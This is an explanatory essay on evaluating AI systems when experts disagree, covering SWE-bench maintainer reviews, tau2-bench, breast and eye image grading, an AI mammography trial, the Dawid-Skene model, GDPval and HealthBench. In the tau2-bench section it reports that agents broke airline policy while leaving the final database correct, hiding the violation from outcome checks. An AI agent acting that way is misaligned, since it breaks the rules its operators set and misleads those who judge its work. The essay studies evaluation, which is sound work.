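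Even thorough tests leave out some of what developers want from a fix. In an open-source project, maintainers decide which changes to merge into the project's main code. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-written fixes, most of which had passed the tests. The fixes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). The maintainers weren't told which fixes came from a model. They accepted each fix or asked for changes, as in their normal work, but they couldn't run the project's automatic checks and were instructed to overlook missing tests.

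A low acceptance rate might only mean that maintainers are strict or inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a rate of 34% would become an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24.2 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

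The gap changes what the benchmark implies about AI progress. METR estimated how long a person would need for tasks that each model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments, though both estimates are rough because the benchmark's tasks vary little in length.

Maintainers rejected a third of the changes their own projects had merged. On average, they rated these changes about 90% of the way to being acceptable, so most of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches, not whether the fix worked. The adjustment assumes that maintainers are equally inconsistent about human and AI fixes. They may also have recognised some of the human fixes, which were already part of the project. That would have raised the 68% and made the models look worse by comparison.

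Maintainers rejected some fixes because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or didn't resolve the issue. Better tests could in principle catch a fix that breaks something or doesn't work. Conventions are harder to test, and each project's maintainers set their own, so a fix that suits one project may not suit another. The adjusted gap between tests and maintainers was 18 points for the machine learning library scikit-learn and 43 for the testing tool pytest. But only two maintainers reviewed for scikit-learn and one for pytest, so the difference may come from the reviewers as much as from the projects.

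These results don't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, because each had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after maintainers comment on it. METR thinks that better prompting could resolve many of the remaining problems, and newer models may do better anyway.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every fix that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 such fixes, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix. This result may differ from OpenAI's first audit because that audit covered problems a strong model kept failing, while METR's 31 fixes were a small, non-random sample. Maintainers also apply a stricter standard than the tests, and might reject a working fix for its style. A SWE-bench score can therefore understate how many bugs a model can fix and overstate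 how many of its fixes a project would merge.

### Three questions about one conversation

The benchmark tau2-bench tests AI agents on customer service. A simulated customer asks the agent for something, such as cancelling a flight, and the agent can change records in a company's database within the limits of a written policy. The benchmark mainly compares the final state of the database with a recorded correct one. If the agent cancels a booking when the policy forbids it, the final state is wrong and the agent fails, even if it was polite to the customer.

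For *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 of these conversations, called episodes, using the benchmark's airline and retail tasks. Im and a colleague then separately labelled 120 of them without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. They answered three yes-or-no questions about each episode, and the answers could differ. For example, if the agent confirmed a request correctly but applied it to the wrong item, the labels under their guidelines were "no" for the request, "yes" for the policy and "no" for the database change.

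| Question | Episodes in dispute, of 120 | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent handle the request correctly, or properly refuse it? | 19 | 84.2% | 0.69 |
| Did the agent comply with the policy? (first round) | 42 | 65.0% | 0.32 |
| Did the agent comply with the policy? (narrower criterion) | 31 | 74.2% | 0.31 |
| Was it right to change the database, or to leave it alone? | 30 | 75.0% | 0.48 |

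After the first round, the two met and narrowed the policy question to count an agent as compliant if the final state complied with the policy, even if the agent had made and corrected a mistake on the way. They then separately answered that question again. They agreed more often, but kappa fell slightly because both now said "yes" more often, which raised chance agreement from about 0.49 to about 0.63. Using the second-round answers for the policy question, they disagreed on at least one question in 62 of the 120 episodes.

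Im weighted the 120 episodes to represent all 2,160 and compared the benchmark's verdicts with the final human labels on each question. They agreed in 81.8% of episodes on the request and 75.8% on the database decision. On policy they agreed in only 65.3%, less than the 68.8% that would come from always answering "compliant". A company could therefore use the benchmark's score as a fair guide to whether an agent handles requests correctly, but not to whether it follows policy. One reason is that an agent can break a rule and still leave the database in the right state. Im cites a study of the airline tasks by Rabinovich and colleagues that found hidden policy violations in 8–17% of the calls that changed data, even when the final state was correct.

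The questions also help identify particular kinds of failure. In 11 of the labelled episodes, the agent changed the database when it should have left it alone. A language model that graded the episodes by reading the conversations passed all 11. A simple rule caught all of them by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred. But the rule caught only 24 of the 53 episodes in which the annotators judged the database decision wrong. In most of the others, the agent was right to make a change but made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

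Even with separate questions, the two annotators had to decide what each question meant. They chose to forgive corrected mistakes, but an airline might prefer a stricter criterion if an agent had briefly cancelled a passenger's seat. While settling their remaining disagreements by discussion (adjudication), they also decided that if a customer confirmed a change and then ended the conversation before the agent made it, the agent's failure to act would count as wrong. This rule applied to seven episodes, and another pair of annotators might have excused the agent.

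Every episode received a final label, but Im, the study's author, and a colleague at the same company had settled the disputed ones. Im therefore repeated the analysis using only the labels on which the two had agreed independently. The main conclusions held for the request and the database decision, but the ranking of the automatic evaluators changed for policy.

An evaluator who wants one overall score also has to decide how to combine the answers. Im counts an episode as fully correct only if all three answers are "yes", which was true of 55 of the 120 episodes. A company that cares most about forbidden changes might give the question about them more weight.

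Im proposes making compliance with a policy easier to judge by turning each clause into a condition that a program can check against the record of the agent's actions, and setting aside the parts that need interpretation. A rule against cancelling within 24 hours of departure would be easy to convert. If the policy allowed exceptions for "hardship", someone would still have to decide what qualifies.

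## Medical images: a fact that experts see differently

A passenger's situation counts as "hardship" only if it fits what the airline means by the word. Whether a patient has a tumour depends much less on wording, so in that respect reading a medical image is closer to mathematics. But no program can check the reading as Lean checks a proof. Usually only specialists who read such images themselves can say whether an AI system read one correctly, and they often disagree.

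Elmore and colleagues measured how often this happens with breast biopsies, tissue samples that a pathologist examines under a microscope. Doctors usually treat the pathologist's diagnosis as final. Between 2011 and 2014, 115 pathologists from eight US states each diagnosed 60 cases from a set of 240, with one slide per case. The researchers grouped the diagnoses into four categories of increasing severity: harmless, atypia (abnormal cells that aren't cancer but raise the risk of it), ductal carcinoma in situ, or DCIS (cancer cells that haven't spread beyond a milk duct), and invasive cancer.

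| Reference diagnosis | Same category | More serious category | Less serious category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% |

Overall, 75.3% of the 6,900 diagnoses matched the reference, but the researchers had deliberately included many difficult cases. Atypia made up 30% of their set, compared with only 4–10% of biopsies in practice, and nearly a quarter of real biopsies show invasive cancer. If agreement within each category stayed the same, overall agreement on an ordinary mix of cases would be roughly 85%.

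The reference diagnosis came from three experienced breast pathologists, not from what later happened to the patients. They first diagnosed all 240 cases separately and agreed unanimously on 180, then settled the other 60 by discussion over four day-long meetings. Their first diagnoses matched the eventual consensus 90.3% of the time, but only 80% for atypia. The 75.3% therefore measures agreement with this panel. The researchers had no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predicted patients' outcomes better than the participants' did.

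Atypia is hard to classify partly because tissue varies continuously from normal to malignant, and pathologists have drawn boundaries across that range. The cells on a slide have a definite size and shape, but near a boundary they may have no definite category. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites the 75.3% and 48% figures alongside its own finding that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases involving written health advice.

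### One reader, a vote or a discussion

In medicine, the reference standard is the procedure that doctors accept as settling whether a patient has a condition. The cheapest one is a single specialist's reading, but specialists don't always agree even with themselves. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites earlier work in which pathologists re-read biopsies after six months and gave the same diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of DCIS cases and 53% of atypia cases. For atypia, that is barely higher than their 48% agreement with the expert panel. Much of the disagreement over atypia may therefore come from individual pathologists' inconsistency rather than from consistent differences between them, although the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable.

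A majority vote among several readers can reduce the effect of one person's slips. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, tested how well this works for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause vision loss. Three retina specialists separately graded 1,958 photographs of the back of the eye on a five-step scale, then discussed every disagreement until all three gave the same grade.

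If the adjudicated grades are correct, each specialist working alone detected only 74.4–82.1% of the images with moderate or worse disease (their sensitivity). All three correctly cleared 99% of the other images (their specificity). The majority vote had a sensitivity of 88.1%, so the specialists identified the remaining 11.9% of the diseased images only in the discussion.

A vote can't correct a mistake that most of the readers make. On one of the breast slides, two of the three expert panellists at first missed a tiny area of invasive cancer. A vote would have recorded the slide as not invasive, but the panel confirmed the invasion when it met. In the eye photographs, dust on the camera lens could look like a microaneurysm, a small bulge in a blood vessel that is an early sign of disease. The same dust appeared in many images, so it kept causing disagreement until the specialists discussed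 it.

The choice between a vote and adjudication also affected what Krause and colleagues could learn about their AI model. They tested whether sharper images helped it detect mild or worse disease, measuring the probability that it scored a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Sharper images raised this probability from 0.952 to 0.984 when the model was compared with the adjudicated grades, but by only about one percentage point when it was compared with the majority vote. A team that relied on the vote might have dropped the sharper images even though they improved the model.

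But adjudication can change the standard as well as apply it. The specialists found that the official definitions didn't settle some cases, such as whether an image with many haemorrhages showed moderate or severe disease, so they agreed on more precise definitions. Afterwards they said they had been more exact than doctors usually are in practice. A model that disagrees with their grade may therefore have made a mistake, or it may have graded the image as most eye doctors would.

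A group's consensus might also depend on who was in it, for example if one member was especially persuasive. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, four panels that worked remotely reached grades very close to those of an in-person panel, with weighted kappas between 0.92 and 0.96. This suggests that the result doesn't depend much on the particular specialists, but the panels could still all be wrong in the same way. Krause and colleagues had to judge swelling at the centre of the retina from fatty deposits visible in a flat photograph. A proper diagnosis generally needs stereoscopic images or a scan that shows depth, and specialists can't recover depth information that the camera didn't record by discussing the photograph.

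When evaluators compare an AI model with doctors, a doctor who helped set the reference standard gets credit for agreeing with their own label, while the model doesn't. Evaluators can avoid this by leaving out one doctor at a time and scoring both that doctor and the model against the rest of the panel. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) set out to do this with 716 cases from a public dataset, each labelled by three dermatologists. All three had considered the photographs usable in 318 cases, but the study could use only 78 of these because it had to reconstruct which diagnoses came from the same dermatologist. The dermatologists had been less confident about those 78 cases than about the other 240, so the comparison covers unusually difficult cases.

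### Biopsy and follow-up

A reference standard can also use evidence from outside the image. If a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, shows a suspicious area, a biopsy can usually reveal whether it is cancer. A pathologist still has to read the biopsy, and Elmore and colleagues found that pathologists disagree, though much less often about invasive cancer than about atypia.

The larger weakness is that doctors take biopsies only where they suspect something. In a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, radiologists recalled about 2% of the women for further examination. The rest had no biopsy, so biopsies alone could show how many of the recalled women had cancer but not how many cancers the radiologists had missed.

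The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast cancer screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system sorted the mammograms into those needing one radiologist and those needing two, and marked suspicious areas for them. To find the cancers that screening had missed, the researchers later counted interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*). *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found at screening, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers.

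| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All known cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Share found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI-supported screening found a larger share of the known cancers without more false alarms. It also cut the number of readings by 44%. The trial tested radiologists working with an AI system, so these figures don't measure the accuracy of the AI alone.

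The difference in interval cancers was less certain. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial met its main aim, which was to show that AI-supported screening wasn't more than 20% worse on this measure.

Follow-up is slow, and its results don't correspond exactly to what the radiologists missed. Some interval cancers grow so fast that they may not have been visible at the screening. A slow-growing cancer that the radiologists missed may cause no symptoms for years, in which case nobody counts it.

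The trial's figures show how much this can matter for cancers in situ. AI-supported screening found 68 of these and standard screening found 45. Gommers and colleagues report that 75 of the interval cancers in the AI-supported group and 89 in the standard group were invasive, so the remaining 7 and 4, respectively, were presumably in situ. That gives a sensitivity of 68/75, or 91%, with AI support and 45/49, or 92%, without it. AI-supported screening found about 50% more in situ cancers but had no higher sensitivity, probably because in situ cancers that radiologists miss rarely cause symptoms within two years. If the standard group had 20 more undetected in situ cancers, its real sensitivity would have been 45/69, or 65%.

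The usual formula can therefore make screening look better than it is, as *Future Prospects of Colorectal Cancer Screening* explains. It counts slow-growing cancers when screening finds them but often leaves them out when screening misses them. An alternative compares the interval cancers with the number of cancers that doctors would have expected to diagnose over the same period without any screening:

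sensitivity = 1 − interval cancers / cancers expected without screening

*Sensitivity of latex agglutination faecal occult blood test* applied both formulas to a bowel cancer programme in Florence. Over two years the programme had found 65 cancers and missed 16 that surfaced later, which gives a sensitivity of about 80% by the usual formula. The alternative gave 71.5%, which implies an expected total of only about 56 cancers without screening, although 81 were diagnosed. The alternative's weakness is that it relies on an estimate of the expected number, and people who attend screening may have a different risk of cancer from the general population.

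### Cancers that would never have caused harm

The two groups in the Swedish trial were almost the same size, and participants were assigned to them at random. The groups should have had about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI-supported group. Some of the difference may be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers would probably have caused symptoms after the two years of follow-up, in which case the AI system helped doctors find them early. Others might never have caused harm.

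Doctors call the detection of a harmless cancer "overdiagnosis." *Overdiagnosis in Lung Cancer Screening* distinguishes it from a false positive, in which the patient has no cancer. In overdiagnosis, a pathologist who examines the biopsy correctly identifies cancer. Further tests won't reveal a mistake, because the lesion meets the definition of the disease.

The biopsy shows whether the cells are cancerous, but the patient may also want to know whether the cancer would have harmed her if nobody had found it. That depends partly on how long she would otherwise have lived, so no image or tissue sample could fully settle the question. If two women had identical tumours, only the younger one might live long enough for hers to cause symptoms. *Overdetection of Breast Cancer* cites an estimate by Ryser and colleagues that 15% of the cancers found by screening American women aged 50–74 every two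 years were overdiagnosed. About a third of these would never have progressed. The other two-thirds were growing, but the women would have died of something else before the cancer caused symptoms.

Follow-up can't show whether an individual's cancer was overdiagnosed either, because doctors normally treat the cancers they find. If a woman is well ten years after treatment, the treatment may have saved her, or she may never have needed it. Researchers can only estimate how common overdiagnosis is across a population. According to *Overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening*, a trial would need a control group that was never screened to measure it properly, and would need to follow both groups for more than two decades or until everyone had died. No trial has done both. Published estimates for breast cancer range from 0 to 50% of detected cancers, as *ESR Essentials* reports, partly because researchers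 define overdiagnosis differently.

An evaluator who uses biopsies as the reference standard counts every overdiagnosed cancer as a success for the AI system. Under the extreme assumption that all 65 extra cancers in the trial were harmless, excluding them would lower the sensitivity of AI-supported screening to 273/355, or 76.9%, and shrink its lead over standard screening from 6.7 percentage points to 3.1. In 2023 medwireNews reported that commentators on the trial's early results wanted to know whether the additional in situ cancers were harmless. Hernström and colleagues later found that about half of these additional cancers were high-grade, and that the number of lowest-grade ones did not increase. This makes it less likely that the extra cancers found with AI support were mainly harmless, but it can't show how many of them the women would have been better off not knowing about.

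### Estimating the diagnosis and the readers' errors together

Many image datasets have labels from several readers but no biopsy or follow-up for each patient. A majority vote gives the readers equal weight even if one is much more reliable than the others. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene described how to estimate each reader's error rates without knowing any of the correct answers, and researchers still build on their model.

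The model assumes that every case has one true label, which nobody observes. Each reader has a table of probabilities, known as a confusion matrix, for the answers they give when the true label is cancer and when it is not. For a yes-or-no question, the table amounts to the reader's sensitivity and specificity. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, use this formula for the probability that the true label is c, given the readers' answers:

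P(c | answers) = μ_c ∏ π_r(c, y_r) / Σ_k μ_k ∏ π_r(k, y_r)

μ_c is the share of all cases whose true label is c, and y_r is the answer that reader r gave. π_r(c, y_r) is the probability that this reader gives that answer when the true label is c, and ∏ multiplies these probabilities across all readers. The denominator adds up the same product for every possible label k, so that the label probabilities sum to 1.

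Suppose 10% of patients have cancer. Reader A has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, and says a patient has cancer. Readers B and C each have a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.80, and both say she doesn't.

Cancer: 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.0081

No cancer: 0.90 × 0.01 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.00576

Probability of cancer: 0.0081 / (0.0081 + 0.00576) ≈ 0.58

The model's answer differs from the majority's because reader A almost never reports a cancer that isn't there, while B and C each miss three cancers in ten. But the result is sensitive to small errors in these rates. If A's specificity were 0.98 instead of 0.99, the probability of cancer would be 0.41 and the model's answer would match the majority's. An evaluator needs A's answers on many hundreds of healthy patients to tell those two values apart.

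In practice nobody knows the error rates in advance, so the model estimates them in a loop that statisticians call expectation–maximisation:

1. Take the majority answers as a first guess at how common each label is, and assume that every reader is nearly always right.
2. Use the formula to calculate the probability of each label for every case.
3. Use these probabilities as fractional counts to estimate the error rates again. In the example, A's answer counts as 0.58 of a detected cancer and 0.42 of a false alarm. B's answer counts as 0.58 of a missed cancer and 0.42 of a correct all-clear, and so does C's. Adding up the counts over all cases gives each reader a new sensitivity and specificity, and gives a new estimate of how common cancer is.
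4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the estimates no longer fit the answers noticeably better than in the previous round.

This can work without any correct answers because three readers' answers provide as many independent numbers as the model has unknowns. If each reader says yes or no, there are eight possible patterns of answers. The shares of cases with each pattern must add up to 100%, so only seven of the shares are independent. The model's seven unknowns are how common cancer is and two error rates for each reader. Two readers would provide only three independent numbers for five unknowns, so their answers alone couldn't determine the error rates.

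Even with three readers, a second solution fits the answers equally well. In it, the labels "cancer" and "no cancer" are swapped and every reader is usually wrong. The evaluator has to assume that the readers are mostly right, and the starting point in step 1 steers the loop towards the solution in which they are.

The most important assumption is that readers err independently. Once the true label is fixed, one reader's mistake must not make another's more likely. Multiplying the probabilities in the formula is valid only if this holds. If B and C had trained together and always gave the same answer, their two votes would contain no more information than one. The probability of cancer in the example would then be 0.027 / (0.027 + 0.0072) = 0.79 instead of 0.58.

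Shared mistakes also distort the loop's estimates of each reader's reliability. Suppose three readers each give a false alarm on 20% of healthy eyes. If they err independently, all three will do so on only 0.8% of healthy eyes. If they all mistake the same specks of dust for signs of disease, the figure could be as high as 20%, and the model would treat their unanimous answers as strong evidence of disease. With exactly three readers, the seven unknowns can usually be chosen to fit the seven numbers perfectly, so a good fit doesn't show whether the readers erred independently. An evaluator needs more readers, or some biopsies, to test for independence.

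The model also assumes that a reader's error rates are the same for every case with a given true label. But an obvious tumour is easier to detect than a faint one, and several readers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Finally, the model assumes that each case has one true label, which is reasonable for invasive cancer but more doubtful near the boundary of atypia. Where raters differ in values, the model would treat a minority's opinion as error.

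When people judge the outputs of AI systems, Bonagiri and colleagues keep the estimated probability that each output is correct instead of rounding it to a yes or no. An output with a 0.58 probability of being correct earns 0.58 of a point, and a system's score is the average over its outputs. Under a majority vote, replacing one judge can flip a close decision from 0 to 1 and may change which system ranks first. In their tests, their method gave more stable rankings than voting when the judges varied in reliability. They prove that its rankings stay stable as the number of cases grows, but only if the model's assumptions hold. A stable ranking could still be wrong if the judges shared a mistake.

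### Scoring a system when the diagnosis stays uncertain

For some images, experts can only give a list of possibilities. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, studied AI models that use photographs to choose among 419 skin conditions. For each case, several dermatologists had each written a differential diagnosis, a list of possible conditions in order of likelihood, sometimes with ties.

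The usual way to combine such lists gives a condition 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. The condition with the most points becomes the correct answer, and a model passes if that answer is among its top three guesses. In one case, six dermatologists mainly disagreed about whether a spot was a haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. If tied conditions each get the full points for their place, haemangioma gets 3.5 points and melanoma about 3.3. The usual method records only haemangioma as correct, so a model can pass without listing melanoma.

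Stutz and colleagues instead treat the lists as limited evidence about how likely each condition is. They use a statistical model to draw many sets of probabilities compatible with the six lists. Haemangioma is the most likely condition in some draws and melanoma in others. An AI model's score is the share of draws in which its three guesses include the most likely condition. One AI model listed haemangioma but not melanoma and scored 0.70. Another listed both and scored 1.

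The top diagnosis was significantly uncertain in at least a quarter of the cases. Models typically scored higher under the usual method than under the new one, and a model's accuracy over the whole test could vary by up to four percentage points depending on the draw. Scores fell much further when Stutz and colleagues required a model's top two or three guesses to match the two or three most likely conditions. This stricter test also changed how the models ranked, which could affect which one a developer chooses.

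The evaluator still has to decide how far to trust the dermatologists. The method has a setting for this, and at the highest trust every draw is the same and the uncertainty disappears. Stutz and colleagues found no correct value for the setting and reported results for a range of values. The scores also depend on the choice of statistical model. The AI model that left out melanoma scored 0.70 under the first statistical model and 0.52 under the second. Both statistical models assume that the dermatologists judge independently, which is also the main weakness of Dawid and Skene's approach.

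Stutz and colleagues reviewed some of the most disputed cases with two dermatologists, who attributed most of the disagreements to inconclusive photographs or missing information and only a few to labellers' mistakes. A biopsy could probably have told a haemangioma from a melanoma, so the patient had a definite condition that the photograph didn't show. A model that names only melanoma might be right about the patient and still lose points, because the method scores its guesses against what experts could reasonably conclude from the same photograph.

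Sorting the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty but left many cases unclear. This makes it hard to measure how often a model is right about high-risk patients, because someone first has to decide which patients those are. If the usual method labels the disputed spot a haemangioma, the case is not counted as high-risk, and overlooking the possible melanoma does not lower a model's accuracy on that group.

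The same problem affects systems meant to express their uncertainty. Conformal prediction makes a model's list of possible diagnoses just long enough to include the correct one at a chosen rate. In *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2023), Stutz and colleagues set this rate at 72% for skin conditions, using a single combined label for each case. The lists fell short of that rate by 10% on average when measured against the individual experts' diagnoses. The researchers closed the gap by sampling several labels for each case when they set the length of the lists, drawing each label with the probability implied by the experts' answers.

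## Professional work and health advice, judged by professionals

A sales forecast or a letter of advice has no single correct version, unlike a melanoma diagnosis, which is either right or wrong even if dermatologists can't tell from a photograph. Parts of the work can be wrong, such as a sum or a drug dose, but two professionals can do the same job well in different ways. To score AI systems on such work, evaluators ask professionals to compare two pieces of work or to check one against a written list of criteria, called a rubric.

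### How GDPval compares models with experts

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, relies on comparison. To build it, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and chose 44 occupations within them that they classed as mostly digital, from lawyers and nurses to film editors and concierges. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the deliverable that an expert produced for it. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

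Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reprints one of the tasks. A touring band's audio technician has to draw a one-page stage plot, which shows a venue's crew where each musician, microphone and monitor speaker goes. The request gives many details, such as placing the drummer's speaker at about ten o'clock and numbering the speakers counterclockwise from stage right. Anyone can check those details on the finished page, but whether a crew in a hurry would find it easy to read is a matter of judgement.

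Other professionals from the same occupation graded the deliverables for 220 of the tasks. A grader saw the request, the files and two unlabelled deliverables, one from a model and one from the expert, then chose the better one or called a tie and gave written reasons. Grading took over an hour per comparison. The graders could sometimes guess which deliverable came from a model, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

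Each grader also decides how much weight to give appearance relative to accuracy. GPT-5 followed instructions and did calculations well but lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude Opus 4.1 did best on layout. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points with a new prompt that focused mostly on checking the format of files before submitting them.

The requests contain everything a worker needs to know, and the model gets one attempt and cannot ask questions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to less than half their length, GPT-5 did worse, partly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The scores therefore apply to tasks that somebody has already specified well.

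### GDPval scores since 2025

In the original 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with graders rating its deliverables as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' conference poster *GDPval* (2026) reported about 74% for the best model against industry experts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), published in April, put GPT-5.5 at 84.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3%, but did not state beside the scores whether people or an AI grader had judged the work. OpenAI's announcement of a later model, GPT-6 Astra, gave no GDPval score, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

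All these percentages count ties as successes. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard also reports wins alone, which can give a very different score. A model that tied with the expert on every task would score 100% on wins or ties and 0% on wins alone.

The most current ranking comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It uses the same 220 tasks but compares models with each other. According to its methodology, it picks one of three AI models to judge each comparison: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5. It converts the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings gives the expected share of wins. In late November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the order of these three is uncertain.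 On the usual Elo scale, the ten-point gap between first and third means winning about 51% of comparisons.

This ranking includes no human work, so it can't show how far the leading models have passed the experts. Of the results above, only the 47.6% and the 74% clearly come from people comparing a model's work with an expert's and choosing the better one. Newer models would probably do better still in such comparisons, given how fast the scores rose, but a high Elo rating is only indirect evidence of that.

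### What 71% agreement can mean

Patwardhan and colleagues report that two human graders agreed 71% of the time, and that an AI grader they built from GPT-5 agreed with human graders 66% of the time. They scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader preferred the expert's, and 0.5 for a tie. They then calculated agreement as 1 minus the difference between two scores, so a tie against a win counts as half an agreement. If we simplify by assuming that graders always choose one deliverable, the 71% figure has at least two very different explanations.

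Graders may be fallible. Suppose that one deliverable in every pair really is better, and that each grader independently picks it with probability p. Two graders agree if both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71, so p ≈ 0.82

A perfect AI grader, which always picked the better deliverable, would agree with a single human grader 82% of the time, because human graders disagree with one another. This maximum is the agreement ceiling.

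Or many pairs may be toss-ups. Suppose that in a share c of the pairs the better deliverable is obvious to everyone, and that graders choose at random in the rest. They always agree on the clear pairs and agree on half of the others:

c + (1 − c)/2 = 0.71, so c = 0.42

If a human grader chooses at random on the unclear 58%, even a perfect AI grader would match the human only on the clear 42% and on half of the rest, for a maximum agreement of 71%.

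If the human graders are fallible, the AI grader's 66% would mean that it picks the better deliverable about 75% of the time, clearly less often than people do. If some pairs are toss-ups, the same score would mean that it is right on about 88% of the clear pairs, and it would be only five points below the best possible score.

The 71% alone can't tell these explanations apart, but an evaluator could do so by having more people grade the same pairs.

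| | Fallible graders | Toss-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Two graders agree | 71% | 71% |
| Three graders are unanimous | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Nine graders are unanimous | 18% | 42% |
| Nine graders split 5–4 | 6% | 29% |
| A perfect AI grader matches one grader | 82% | 71% |
| A perfect AI grader matches the majority of nine | 99% | 71% |

GDPval had three graders judge each deliverable, but counting their unanimous verdicts can't show whether graders disagree because they are fallible or because the comparisons are toss-ups. In any 2–1 split, exactly one of the three possible pairs of graders agrees, so the share of unanimous verdicts follows directly from how often two graders agree. With nine graders, the two explanations produce clearly different voting patterns. If graders are fallible, their majority is nearly always right, and an evaluator can raise the ceiling by paying for more of them. If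 the comparisons are toss-ups, the majority verdict stays random however many graders the evaluator pays for.

An evaluator could also show the same grader the same pair again some months later. If graders disagree because of slips or random choices, a grader would repeat their earlier verdict only about 71% of the time. If instead each grader has settled tastes, such as preferring a short memo to a thorough one, they would nearly always repeat their verdicts while still agreeing with each other only 71% of the time. Their disagreements wouldn't be mistakes, and evaluators would have to specify whose taste an AI grader should apply.

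Neither explanation can be exactly right for every model, because GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons. Even a model whose work was always worse would win 18% if graders picked the better deliverable 82% of the time on every pair, and 29% if 58% of pairs were toss-ups. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work is easier to tell from an expert's. Graders presumably agree almost always when one deliverable is much better and much less often when the two are close in quality, so the ceiling depends on which models are tested.

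Part of the agreement also comes from the experts winning most of the time. The four OpenAI models with published win rates won 29% of their comparisons on average. A grader who always chose the expert's deliverable would have agreed with the human graders on roughly 70% of those comparisons, or somewhat fewer if there were many ties. The AI grader agreed with them about as often, at 66%, although that figure also covers other companies' models. A grader who always chose the expert would be useless because it would give every model the same score.

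A chance-corrected measure would make this visible. Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa and alpha less suitable because their verdicts are ordered from loss to tie to win, although alpha can take order into account. They acknowledge that their AI grader cannot fully replace experts. It agreed with people less often when judging the stronger OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that language models tend to favour their own output.

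### Physicians grading health advice

HealthBench, another OpenAI benchmark, scores models' replies in 5,000 health conversations against rubrics that physicians wrote. A criterion might require a reply to tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. To see how well graders agree, OpenAI also had physicians judge whether replies met specific criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 combinations of a conversation, a reply and a criterion.

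Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met, and two physicians who marked criteria at random at that rate would disagree on about 35%. Kappa is therefore roughly 0.36, even though the physicians agreed on more than three-quarters of the cases.

Borgohain and Mariathas wanted to know where the differences come from. They counted "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, and divided the variance, a measure of how much these labels vary, into three parts.

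| Source | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Which physician gave the label | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Which criterion it was about | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

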